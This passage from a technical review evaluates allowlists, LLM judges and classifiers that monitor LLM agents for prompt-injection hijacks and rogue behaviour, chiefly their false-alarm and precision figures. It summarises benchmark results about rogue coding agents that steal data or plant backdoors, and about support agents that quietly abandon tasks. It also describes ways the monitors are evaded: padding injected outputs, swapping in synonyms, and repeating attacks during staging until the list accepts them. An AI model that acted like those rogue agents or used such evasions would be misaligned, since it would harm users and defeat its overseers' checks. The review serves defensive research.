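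| Agent | Tools | States in the automaton | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 15 | 450 | 1.5% |
| Operating-system automation | 45 | not reported | 3.2% |
| Travel planner | 32 | 840 | 8.6% |
| Research agent | 64 | 1,120 | 12.6% |

These differences seem to depend on how freely each agent combines its tools, not just on how many it has. The operating-system agent had more tools than the travel planner, but far fewer attacks against it succeeded. After 500 staging runs per agent, the travel planner's automaton had nearly twice as many states as the customer-service agent's, and the research agent's had about two and a half times as many. An allowlist that permits more sequences is more likely to include the one an attacker needs.

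Such agents probably also cause more false alarms, because an agent that combines tools freely takes more routes that nobody recorded. Its list can therefore be too permissive and too strict at once. Dang also expects more false alarms for agents like these, but gives no figures for the travel planner or the research agent. So we know that the list protects them less, but not how much of their normal work it would stop. The usual remedies, shorter contexts and less pruning, would reduce the false alarms but let even more attacks through.

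### Stide on self-hosted agents

The only one of these tests to run the classic system-call method on LLM agents had a much worse result. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run on a user's own computer and can use its files and command line. The agents did four types of work: coding, answering research questions, system operations and general assistance. For each type, the researchers built a separate stide list with a window of six calls, using 35 to 51 attack-free runs. They recorded 176 runs in total.

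With these lists, Stide then flagged 58 of 60 more attack-free runs, three on each of 20 new tasks. Because the paper is about attacks on an agent's own memory, instructions and settings, it reports separately on the 28 runs that didn't edit those files. Stide flagged 26 of them, so the false alarms didn't come only from agents legitimately editing their own files. The 95% confidence interval for the overall false-positive rate, adjusted for the repeated tasks, is about 92% to 100%.

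Most of what the agents did may still have been familiar. Chen and colleagues flagged a run if it contained at least one unrecorded sequence of six calls, and a program can make thousands of system calls in one run. Suppose each run contains 10,000 sequences, and each sequence has a 0.035% chance of being unrecorded, independently of the others. The list would then cover more than 99.9% of the sequences and still flag 97% of the runs. The early work on Unix programs relied on attacks producing dense clumps of mismatches, and stide has an optional setting that counts the mismatches among recent calls. A rule that required several mismatches close together would probably have flagged fewer of the agents' runs.

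The lists were also built from only about 45 recordings for each type of work, and the test used entirely new tasks, so even a fairly regular agent would probably have done something new. System calls are also much more detailed than tool calls. One request to run a command can start a program that opens dozens of files, and the exact calls may change with the size of a file or the state of the network. The test is therefore weak evidence about a customer-service agent with 15 tools, but it is a reason not to assume that what worked for mail servers will work for a general-purpose agent on someone's computer.

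Checking tool calls instead would not necessarily solve the problem for such agents. Suppose a coding agent does nearly everything through a single tool, `run_command`. Its runs mostly repeat that tool, so a few recordings cover every sequence of tool names, and the Good–Turing estimate is close to zero. But the list would stop almost nothing, because deleting the user's files is also a `run_command` call. The runs differ in the commands themselves, and a list of exact commands would have the same problem as stide, since the agent writes new ones for every task.

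## Whether staging runs resemble deployment

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future runs come from the same source as the recorded ones. In staging, though, testers usually choose the tasks, write the prompts and use one version of the agent and its tools. In deployment, users bring other tasks, and the tools change. An allowlist that refuses 2% of benign runs in staging may therefore refuse far more in deployment.

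### The effect of a new kind of run

Suppose the list wrongly refuses a share *f* of benign runs of the kinds that occurred in staging. In deployment, a share *a* of benign runs is of a new kind, and the list refuses a share *g* of those. The overall false-positive rate is then:

false-positive rate = (1 − a)·f + a·g

If *f* is 2%, *a* is 5% and *g* is 100%, this comes to 1.9% + 5% = 6.9%. In the deployment with 10,000 runs and 10 attacks a day, the list would raise about 690 false alarms a day instead of 200, and nearly three quarters of them would come from the new runs. Precision would fall from 4.3% to 1.3%.

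The table shows other combinations, again with *f* at 2%.

| Share of runs of a new kind | List refuses a quarter of them | List refuses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 6.6% | 21.6% |

The less the new runs resemble the old ones, the more of them the list will refuse. If customers start to complain about a new product, the support agent may still read the ticket, write a summary and send an email, in which case the list will permit most of these runs. If the company lets the agent issue refunds through a new tool, the list will refuse every run that needs it.

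The formula also covers work that was in staging, but in the wrong proportion. Suppose the list blocks 1% of runs that answer questions and 11% of runs that handle returns. If returns make up 10% of staging runs, the overall rate in staging is 2%. If they make up 40% of runs in deployment, the overall rate there is 5%. An operator who measures each kind of task separately can correct for this by weighting each rate by the task's share of deployment runs. This doesn't work for tasks that were missing from staging, because they have no measured rate.

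Even if a list in the same deployment never refused a familiar run, it might always refuse harmless runs of a new kind. If those made up more than one run in 1,100, the list would raise more false alarms than true ones.

### Accidents that become rules

A learned list doesn't separate the features of the staging runs that matter from those that don't. One example policy in AgentGuardian permits file reading only between 07:33 and 20:25. Abaev and colleagues describe this window as normal working hours, but the software set it from the earliest and latest times in the recordings.

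This would do little harm if the recordings were representative. If an operator recorded 60 runs at random times, the next run would have about a 3% chance of falling outside the window, since each of the 61 runs is equally likely to be the earliest or the latest. But testers tend to work during the day. If a fifth of the agent's real work happens at night, the list blocks all of it, and the false-positive rate is the 21.6% shown in the table.

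The hour can still be a useful signal if the recordings cover the whole day. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a detector for data theft that learned how much data each account normally reads from each database table at each hour. It found 29 of 39 thefts in the test environments without adding any false alarms. A version that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups instead.

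AgentGuardian's policy also limits processing time to 9.8 seconds, or about 20 with the twofold tolerance. The limit partly reflects how busy the model provider's servers were during staging. If the servers are slower later, ordinary runs may exceed it even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

The file pattern in the same policy contains another accident. If a reviewer deleted its overly loose last alternative, the agent could read only text files in the Cars folder and those in the AI folder whose names start with "ai-" and end with "-2025". The list would then refuse new AI files once the company started ending their names with "-2026". It would also refuse files in the Cardiology folder, which appears in one of Abaev and colleagues' benign examples. The loose alternative may be there because the staging runs used folders that fit neither of the other two patterns. A reviewer has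 to know what the agent is supposed to read, because they can't tell from the rule alone which of its limits are deliberate.

### Why small samples make some rules too loose

With fewer staging samples, AgentGuardian's text patterns became looser, but a list of call sequences becomes stricter.

The difference comes from how each rule treats unrecorded cases. With fewer runs, the graph of call orders has fewer arrows, so the list blocks more calls. The text patterns have to accept every recorded string and also generalise to new ones. Ten varied strings may share no beginning or ending, and then the simplest pattern that covers them all accepts everything. Among sixty strings, several are likely to share a folder name or a file ending, which the software can use to build a narrower pattern.

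An operator with only a few staging runs can therefore get a list that refuses harmless new sequences but accepts any file name. The false-positive rate measures only the first problem. Abaev and colleagues tried to compare policies built from 10, 20 or 30 samples by testing them on the remaining inputs, but gave up because the patterns from ten samples matched everything. Such patterns never raise false alarms, so operators also need to test the list with inputs it should refuse.

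Praetor's limits on numbers don't have this problem, because a small sample gives a narrow range and more recordings can only widen it.

### Replacing a fifth of the tools

Even a representative set of recordings goes out of date. Dang tested this by replacing a random 20% of an agent's tools while leaving Praetor's list unchanged. The share of benign tasks that failed rose from 2.0% to 24.0%. By the mixture formula, the same increase would occur if about 22% of the tasks had become a new kind that always failed.

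The result probably depends a lot on which tools Dang replaced. For the support agent with 15 tools, 20% would be three tools. Replacing three that it rarely used would make hardly any tasks fail, but replacing `read_ticket` would stop nearly all of them. Dang gives a single figure and doesn't say how much it varied between random choices of tools.

Praetor allows for such changes but requires human approval for every addition to the list. When a person decides that a call blocked by the gateway was legitimate, the call goes into a queue. The profiling software adds the queued calls to the list at the next scheduled update, for instance overnight, and rebuilds only the affected part of the automaton.

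One such update, with 350 approved sequences, greatly reduced the failure rate, to 3.8%, but this was still nearly twice the rate before the change. Dang estimates the work at 8.75 analyst-hours, or 90 seconds per sequence. That may be enough to recognise a routine call to a renamed tool, but it seems short for deciding whether an email to an unfamiliar address was legitimate, which may require reading the ticket.

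Building the queue from blocked calls can also delay approval of a new workflow. If the workflow contains three new calls in a row, the gateway blocks the first, so the agent never reaches the second. After the operator approves the first call, the gateway blocks the second, and the whole workflow may need three nightly updates. Dang's test avoided this, presumably because the approved items were complete sequences. An operator could collect complete sequences by running the changed agent in a test environment or by temporarily having the gateway log calls instead of blocking them.

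Changes in how users phrase their requests had less effect. Dang mixed reworded prompts into the test runs at rates from 10% to 50%, and the failure rate never exceeded 4.2%. If that figure comes from a test in which half of the runs were reworded, the formula implies a failure rate of about 6.4% for the reworded runs. This is some evidence that Praetor's text guards can handle ordinary variation in wording, but the reworded prompts may have differed less from the originals than an angry customer's prompts differ from a tester's.

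### Changes nobody announces

A company knows when it replaces its own tools, but its agents also use tools that other organisations run, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to a set of real MCP tools over 77 days, compared the replies, and counted seven tools as drifting. One of the seven reported current conditions, which change constantly. Three others changed after somebody reinstalled their software, then stayed the same for the rest of the study.

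A change in a tool's replies can put a run outside the allowlist even when the agent calls only familiar tools. Suppose a customer database starts returning results in pages of ten. The agent now has to call it again for each further page, and the recorded staging runs contain no such repetition. The allowlist cannot distinguish these calls from those of an agent that an attacker is making read one record after another.

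Finding the source of a change can also be difficult. *ProbeID* initially counted ten tools as having drifted, then excluded three to reach seven. One of the three lists the folders it may access, and it seemed to drift because something had changed on the measuring machine. An operator who sees a burst of alarms after an update likewise has to consider whether something other than the tools changed, such as the checking software. Dang notes that changing the small model that turns text into vectors invalidates all of Praetor's stored text guards, which the operator then has to rebuild from the recordings.

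### A different model or a stale reference

The agent's LLM can also change. Abaev and colleagues ran their two applications on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, and counted how often benign runs failed because the model made up inputs or chose irrelevant tools.

| Application | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Assistant | 4 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| IT Support | 2 of 40 | 13 of 40 |

Abaev and colleagues don't count these model mistakes as false alarms, but AgentGuardian flagged all six failed GPT-4.1 runs. If it also flagged the other failed runs, a company that switched to the cheaper model would get alarms on 46% of its benign runs from these mistakes alone.

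A new list learned from the smaller model's staging runs can include any mistakes the model makes as easily as its good behaviour. Abaev and colleagues report that smaller models' planning errors entered the recordings and made the policies worse at detecting violations, though they give no figures.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) also directly tests an outdated set of recordings, but for a monitor that looks for failures instead of attacks. It studies customer-service agents that quietly give up, for instance by politely passing a customer to a human without making the booking change. The monitor measures how far the model's internal activity at each step is from the average for successful runs. The paper reports the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful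 one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

They then changed the agent's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. The AUROC was 0.818 for the original agent. For the changed agent, it was 0.793 with the old reference runs and 0.814 with new ones. This pattern fits the theory, but the drop of 0.025 and the recovery could easily be chance, because the test had only 150 changed runs and results at the new temperature varied by about 0.045 from batch to batch.

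A change of temperature is also a mild form of drift, since the model, tools and tasks all stayed the same. Naagarajan and Streif say elsewhere that the reference runs stop being valid when the agent changes, and they advise recalibrating for each deployment and rechecking periodically.

AUROC can also miss a rise in false alarms, the effect that matters most to an operator. Suppose a change adds the same amount to every run's score. Failed runs still rank above successful ones as often as before, so AUROC stays the same. But if the alarm threshold isn't adjusted, many more successful runs now cross it. A stale reference could therefore cause many false alarms without lowering AUROC.

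### Clean recordings or realistic ones

Recording real use is the obvious way to get representative runs, but it may also capture attacks. If one live run in 1,000 is an attack, the chances of recording at least one are as follows.

| Live runs recorded | At least one attack | At least three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 1.4% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 88% |

Without pruning, a single recorded attack puts its sequence on the list. A frequency threshold helps if attacks are few and varied. Praetor normally keeps a state only after three observations, so with 500 runs it would probably prune a single attack unless the attack used common states. With 5,000 runs, three or more attacks are likely, and if they all take the same route, the list will permit that route. Recording more runs helps cover rare legitimate work, but it also makes a fixed threshold less effective against attacks.

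The operator could raise the threshold along with the number of runs, but this would exclude more legitimate work. In the earlier example, a tenth of an agent's work was spread over 1,000 rare routes, so each route occurred in one run in 10,000. These attacks are ten times more common than that, so no frequency threshold can exclude them and keep those routes. An attacker who knows that staging is under way can also repeat the attack until it counts as normal.

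Limits on parameter values are vulnerable in a similar way. A single odd string can widen one of Praetor's text guards, and one run at 3 a.m. would have extended AgentGuardian's permitted hours for everyone.

Detectors based on averages can tolerate more contamination than an allowlist. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to their set of successful ones until failures made up 30% of it. The AUROC of the monitor that reads internal activity hardly changed, from 0.842 to 0.849. The AUROC of a second monitor, which compares the text of each run with the average text of the reference runs, fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They explain that most steps in a failed run are normal, so failed runs barely affect an average over steps. The text monitor uses one vector per run, so each failure's unusual wording enters the average. The added runs were failures, not attacks, so the experiment didn't measure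 how well either monitor would withstand deliberate poisoning. An allowlist has less protection than either monitor because it doesn't average the recorded routes.

AgentGuardian and Praetor both assume clean recordings. Abaev and colleagues suggest setting a minimum frequency for inputs instead of reviewing rare ones manually. Dang treats poisoned staging data as out of scope and relies on the isolated test environment and purpose-written prompts.

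This keeps attackers out, but the list then reflects what the prompt writers thought of. Naagarajan and Streif's results suggest how much that can matter. Their agents served a customer simulated by another LLM. When they switched that LLM from GPT-4o to Qwen2.5-32B, the text monitor's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, barely better than guessing. Each figure used reference runs made with the same simulated customer, so stale references didn't cause the drop. The AUROC of the monitor that reads internal activity rose from 0.781 to 0.810. The text monitor's drop is large, although the samples were small, with 21 successful runs in the first set and 13 in the second.

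A learned allowlist doesn't use the text of the conversation, so differences between staging and deployment may affect it less than they affected the text monitor. But customers still influence which calls the agent makes. A simulated customer may give the order number at once, while a real one gives the wrong number, corrects it and then asks about a second order. The agent makes different calls in each case, so a list built with the simulated customer would be missing some of them.

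Synthetic users can also introduce assumptions in other ways. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* combined benchmark runs into longer sessions for twelve invented users, because single runs were too short to show a person's habits. Each user got a random mixture of email, calendar, file and other tasks, and their own speed. How easily a detector can tell these users apart depends on how different the researchers made them.

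One of the simulated attacks in that benchmark gradually shifts a user's mix of tasks toward another user's. In a real office, the same shift happens when an employee takes over a colleague's job. Every such shift in the benchmark is an attack by design, but a deployed monitor would have to distinguish attacks from job changes.

### The DARPA data

Intrusion detection researchers have faced this problem before. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues) describes a large comparison of detectors that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA. The laboratory imitated the network of a small government site, generated three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, and launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Eight research sites took part, and the paper reports false alarms below ten a day.

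Soon afterward, John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the evaluation's organisers had published relatively little about how they validated the test data, and that some of their methods might have biased the results. There was therefore little reason to think that the harmless traffic in the test resembled harmless traffic on a real network.

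In *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university department's server. They found signs that a detector could catch some new attacks by responding to quirks of the simulation, with an artificially low false-alarm rate. When they mixed real traffic into the simulated data, five anomaly detectors caught fewer attacks, but the reasons for the detections made more sense.

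A later analysis shows how this could happen. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, report that the harmless traffic lacked damaged or unusual packets (the small units in which networks send data). Real networks produce such packets all the time. A detector that treated anything malformed as an attack could therefore seldom be wrong in the simulation, yet raise constant false alarms on a real network.

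In the abstract of a doctoral dissertation, *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks*, Mahoney reports that the best system caught 75% of new attacks in the DARPA data with ten false alarms a day, but calls this result misleading because the algorithms were sensitive to quirks in the simulated background traffic. Researchers kept using the data anyway "for lack of anything better", according to KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter.

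Tests of learned allowlists for agents have similar weaknesses. Abaev and colleagues generated the benign inputs for staging and testing in the same way, by varying the input values. The 10% refusal rate therefore shows how well the policies cover new inputs from the same generator, not how well they cover what real users would type. Praetor's benign runs and attacks came from different collections, which could make the attacks easier to recognise, as the quirks of the DARPA simulation did.

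Mahoney and Chan's remedy would also work for agents. Researchers could record a deployed agent's ordinary runs, insert attacks into some of them in a safe copy of the system, and count how many the allowlist catches. The benign runs would contain the errors, retries and odd requests of real use. The attacks would still be artificial, but each would begin in the middle of the agent's normal work.

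### Trial periods and approved updates

Operators can do part of this themselves with a trial period, in which the gateway checks live calls and logs alarms but doesn't block anything. The trial measures the false-positive rate on real work, including tasks that staging missed. It also records new workflows in full, because the gateway doesn't stop the agent at the first unfamiliar call.

The trial has to cover the agent's normal cycle of work. A two-week trial may miss a report the agent prepares at the end of each month, and no trial of reasonable length will include everything that happens once a year. The gateway also doesn't stop attacks during the trial, so separate written rules should still block the most dangerous calls.

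Operators must then decide which logged sequences to add to the allowlist. In the standard example, each day of the trial produces about 200 false alarms and 9 real ones. Approving every sequence would remove most of the false alarms but also allow the attacks. Operators therefore need to review the sequences manually, although the log entries alone may not be enough to tell attacks from harmless work. Dang suggests a second LLM could group blocked calls and summarise them for the analyst. That would save time, but an attacker's text might mislead this model as well.

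A reviewer's mistake is less likely to be corrected if it approves an attack than if it rejects a legitimate sequence. After an attack is approved, later attacks that use the same route and permitted values raise no alarm, so nobody has a reason to look at the decision again. A rejected legitimate sequence will probably cause another alarm, and somebody can then correct the decision. Reviewers should therefore leave doubtful sequences off the list, even though this means more false alarms.

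Praetor's update procedure also adds routes to the list but never removes them. After a company replaces a tool, the routes that used the old one stay on the list unless someone deletes them, and over several years the list may permit many things the agent no longer needs to do. The operator could delete routes that the agent has not used for some months, but this would also delete the routes for yearly tasks.

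An operator can test each update before it takes effect. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) does this for a monitor that compares users' prompts with examples of normal and suspicious requests. Users label each alarm as true or false, which adds the prompt to the suspicious or normal examples, respectively. The system then evaluates both the old and new sets of examples. An operator could similarly replay known attacks and recent legitimate runs against the old and new versions of an allowlist. An update that permits an attack the old list blocked would then go back to the reviewer.

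The collections used for this test can also go out of date. *Nautilus Compass* set its alarm thresholds on 100 synthetic prompts, and its update test appears to use the same ones. Such a test can show whether an update has made the monitor worse on those prompts, but not whether it now suits its real users better. To check that, an operator has to keep adding recent, reviewed runs to the test collection, which takes the same manual work as keeping the list up to date.

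## How many alarms are real in tests on agents

A high share of attacks, as in AgentGuardian's test, is common in such evaluations. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reviewed eleven of them, including those of Praetor, TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry. Where a test set mixed attacks with benign runs, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of it, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. The paper also tested trained detectors and an LLM monitor to see what happens to their alarms when attacks are rare. None of these detectors is an allowlist, but several use the same records of tool calls that allowlists do.

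### Seven results on one test set

The main data come from AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 agent runs that an LLM generated for email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. In 5,536 of them, instructions in a tool's output hijack the agent, and in another 1,500 the attack fails. The rest are benign, with 4,000 ordinary runs and 1,500 that are hard to tell from attacks. The tests used 831 hijacked runs, 600 ordinary benign runs and 225 of those hard benign runs.

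The simplest detector uses ten numbers about a run's behaviour, such as how many different tools the agent called and how long their outputs were. Others add the number of calls to each tool, the order of the calls, or the full text of the run. The researchers set each trained detector's threshold at the level that caught 80% of hijacked runs in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta for having an LLM judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. AlignmentCheck flags a run if the LLM judges that any action does not.

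In the table, AUROC measures how well each detector ranks hijacked runs above benign ones. The last column gives the result of applying the precision formula to the measured rates.

| What the detector uses | AUROC | Hijacked runs flagged | Benign runs flagged | Precision if 2% are attacks | Precision if 0.1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
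| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Behaviour and call order | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 1.5% |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0 of 825 | at least 77% | at least 15% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

A seventh detector, which turns the text of each step into a vector, had an AUROC of 0.998 and flagged about 0.1% of benign runs. At a 2% attack rate, over 90% of its alarms would be real.

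The detector with tool counts has a high AUROC, 0.879, but this can be misleading when attacks are rare. About half of the test runs were attacks, so roughly 80% of its alarms were real. If 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise 203 alarms in every 1,000 runs, and only about 15 would be real. At 0.1%, there would be about 250 false alarms for each real one. The AUROC would be the same in all three cases, because it measures how often the detector rates a random hijacked run as more suspicious than a random benign one, which doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

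Discarding hijacked runs until they make up 2% of the test set would imitate rare attacks, but it would leave only 17 attacks alongside 825 benign runs. An earlier version of the study discarded runs this way, and one of its confidence intervals was about two and a half times as wide as in the current version, which keeps all 831 attacks and gives them less weight. Weighting is more precise, but it still assumes that the attacks and benign runs in deployment resemble those in the test.

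A stricter threshold would improve precision but miss more attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision averaged over all thresholds is 23% for the detector with tool counts and 38% for the detector with call order. A basic allowlist doesn't give the operator this choice, because a sequence is either on the list or not. Changing the context width or the pruning threshold has a similar effect, but in much coarser steps.

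### Difficult benign runs and failed attacks

The detector with tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of difficult ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all benign runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. The 7.6% in the table is for a mix in which 27% of benign runs were difficult. Changing this mix can therefore affect precision as much as a threefold change in the attack rate.

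This detector also flagged 21.8% of the runs in which the attack failed. Whether those alarms are false depends on what the security team wants to know. There may be many of them, because models obeyed at most 8% of the injections in the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, so at least eleven injections failed for each one that succeeded. An allowlist has an advantage here because it should not raise an alarm when the agent reads an injection, ignores it and carries on with its usual calls.

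### Why the best detectors failed elsewhere

The researchers found that the detectors probably got their near-perfect results by learning how AgentDrift was made, so these results are weak evidence against the claim that rare attacks make most alarms false. Each kind of run in AgentDrift has its own template. In the training data, for example, "2026" occurs in 74% of the ordinary benign runs, none of the difficult benign runs and about 5% of the hijacked runs. Removing all digits hardly changed the result, so many other words must also distinguish the kinds of run.

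The problem also appeared on a second benchmark, AgentDojo. The researchers trained their detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on 2,294 hijacked and 392 benign recorded AgentDojo runs. Every AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The detector with tool counts flagged 22.4% of benign runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so an alarm gave no evidence that a run was hijacked. The full-text detector raised no false alarms because it flagged nothing.

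The same detectors could classify the AgentDojo runs when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.996. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful attack, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure.

AlignmentCheck, which the researchers hadn't trained on either benchmark, did well on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.93 for both models. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of benign ones. Its precision would be 32% at a 2% attack rate (95% confidence interval 20% to 59%) and about 2.3% at a 0.1% attack rate. This somewhat supports checking calls against the user's request, although Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it for that benchmark. Its precision was about six times as high as on AgentDrift, so even a detector that works on both benchmarks has no single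 precision figure.

### Unfamiliar tools and attackers who adapt

The same study hid the names of some tools to simulate tools added after training. When all the names were hidden, the AUROC of the detector that used call order fell from 0.936 to 0.674, below the 0.830 of the detector that used only behaviour. The share of benign runs that the call-order detector flagged rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. If 2% of runs were attacks, at most 2.7% of its alarms would then be real, even if it caught every attack.

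The detector's training data contained no unknown tools, so its output for them was essentially arbitrary. Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training largely solved this. The detector trained this way flagged between 5.3% and 7.0% of benign runs, regardless of how many names were missing in the test. This fix doesn't suit a strict allowlist, because refusing unknown tools is part of its purpose.

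Attackers can also exploit the features a detector relies on. The hijacked runs in AgentDrift had unusually short tool outputs. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each injected output, the detector that used tool counts caught 3.3% of attacks instead of 77.1%, and the one that used call order caught none. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent.

Praetor checks only the tool calls, so output length does not affect it. However, Dang reports that 18% of attacks that substituted synonyms got past unmaintained text guards in Praetor, and concludes that sensitive parameters need exact lists of permitted values.

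### An LLM judge and 847 patterns

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested four monitors on coding agents. They call a run "rogue" if the agent does something harmful outside its task, such as stealing data or installing a hidden way back into the system. They used frontier models to generate the runs from patterns in real security incidents, then tested each monitor on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean runs of the same tasks.

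| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Precision if 8.1% are rogue | Precision if 0.1% are rogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 1.7% |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| 23 categories of behavioural rules | 24.1% | 25.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Text patterns, then the judge if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 13% | 0.2% |

The judge's 60% is a projection to a larger collection in which 8.1% of runs (639 of 7,935) were rogue. Felicia and colleagues call this rate realistic and even conservative, since other benchmarks report higher failure rates. But those benchmarks try to provoke failures, so their rates are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use. At one rogue run in 1,000, the same judge would raise about 58 false alarms for each real one.

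The projection also depends on a false-positive rate estimated from few errors, because the judge flagged only 6 of the 108 clean runs. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2% to 12%. This puts the judge's precision between 42% and 80% if 8.1% of runs are attacks, and between 0.8% and 4.4% if 0.1% are.

Combining the patterns with the judge gave much worse results than using the judge alone. The patterns handled every step on which they were confident, so their mistakes on those steps never reached the judge. Similarly, the calls that Agent-Sentry's classifier blocks never reach its judge.

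The test also recorded when each alarm occurred. A run counts as caught even if the monitor flagged a harmless step before the agent went rogue, and more than three quarters of the pattern monitor's detections came that early. If early detections count as false alarms, its precision at the 8.1% rate falls from 8.9% to about 2%. The judge's precision falls less, from 60% to about 56%, because only 7% of its detections were early.

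Tests of allowlists could have the same flaw. If a list blocks an unusual but harmless call early in an attack run, counting that run as a detection overstates how well the list detects attacks.

### Tasks that appear in both training and test data

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much a result can depend on how the data is split. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks, with 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and the test data. Zavrak compared this with a split that keeps all sessions of a task together.

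| What the classifier reads | AUROC, random split | AUROC, separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, a code for the parameters and output length | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of parameters and outputs | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With a random split, the classifier can learn which tools go with which task and recognise those tasks in the test set. The text-based classifier's performance drops less on new tasks, presumably because it relies more on signs of the attacks themselves.

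Keeping tasks apart made no clear difference on AgentDrift. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* attributes this to all tasks in an AgentDrift domain sharing the same tools, so a new task brings no new ones.

The 0.640 also reflects how much the attacks change the order of calls. Most attacks in RAS-Eval alter parameter values or tool outputs but not the choice of tools, so a list of tool sequences without value limits would probably miss many of them. Most of the attacks in Dang's test of Praetor used tools in an unfamiliar order. The two tests give opposite impressions of how useful the order of calls is, largely because their attacks differ.

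Even values can be hard to judge. In one of Zavrak's test runs, a text-based classifier caught 87% of attacks that changed both parameters and outputs, but only 21 of 57 (37%) that changed parameters alone. Replacing one file path with another changes the text very little. An exact list of permitted paths would catch the replacement unless the attacker's path was already on it.

The best classifier on this dataset, a set of decision trees, caught 92.7% of attacks in new tasks and flagged 7.1% of benign sessions. Attacks make up 86% of the dataset, and at that share about 99% of the classifier's alarms would be real. If 1% of sessions were attacks, 12% of its alarms would be real, and if 0.1% were attacks, 1.3% would be.

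### Precision for AgentGuardian, Praetor and Agent-Sentry

The published tests of learned lists are smaller, but the same formula shows what their results imply. The table uses these measurements:

- AgentGuardian caught 18 of 20 violations, and Abaev and colleagues counted 8 of 80 benign runs as wrongly refused.
- Praetor stopped about 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In Dang's test, 2 of 100 benign tasks failed because of it.
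- *Agent-Sentry* blocked 94.3% of successful injections and stopped about 6 of 126 benign runs.

Praetor has two rows because counting only failed tasks may miss some of its alarms. The gateway blocked 12 calls, which could have come from between 2 and 12 of the 100 runs.

| System | 1% of runs are attacks | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGuardian | 8.3% (4.6–17%) | 0.9% (0.5–2.0%) | 0.09% (0.05–0.2%) |
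| Praetor, 2 runs with alarms | 33% (12–80%) | 4.6% (1.4–29%) | 0.5% (0.1–3.8%) |
| Praetor, 12 runs with alarms | 7.6% (4.7–13%) | 0.8% (0.5–1.5%) | 0.08% (0.05–0.15%) |
| Agent-Sentry | 17% (8.6–35%) | 1.9% (0.9–5.1%) | 0.2% (0.09–0.5%) |

The ranges in brackets come from the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate. They leave out uncertainty in the detection rate, which affects precision less. If Praetor caught only 82% of attacks and missed the rest because they used synonyms, its precision at a 0.1% attack rate would fall from 4.6% to 3.9%. AgentGuardian's detection rate is less certain because it comes from only 20 violations. If the true rate were 68%, the low end of its interval, AgentGuardian's precision would be about a quarter lower.

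At an attack rate of 0.1%, every range in the table is well below 50%. At 1%, most alarms could be real only under the more favourable reading of Praetor's test. Comparisons between systems are much less reliable than these findings, because each system was tested on different tasks and attacks.

Other reasonable ways of counting would also change the figures. If the six benign runs that AgentGuardian flagged because of the model's own mistakes count as false alarms, its precision at an attack rate of 0.1% falls from 0.9% to 0.5%.

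Agent-Sentry's row comes from a test on the same runs that the designers used to fit the rules. On held-out public runs, the version with hand-made detectors would have a precision of 0.7% at the 0.1% attack rate. The XGBoost version would have a precision of 2.6% on new runs from the designers' own collection, but only 0.25% when moved from that collection to the public benchmarks, a drop as large as if attacks had become ten times rarer.

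### Zero false alarms in a small test

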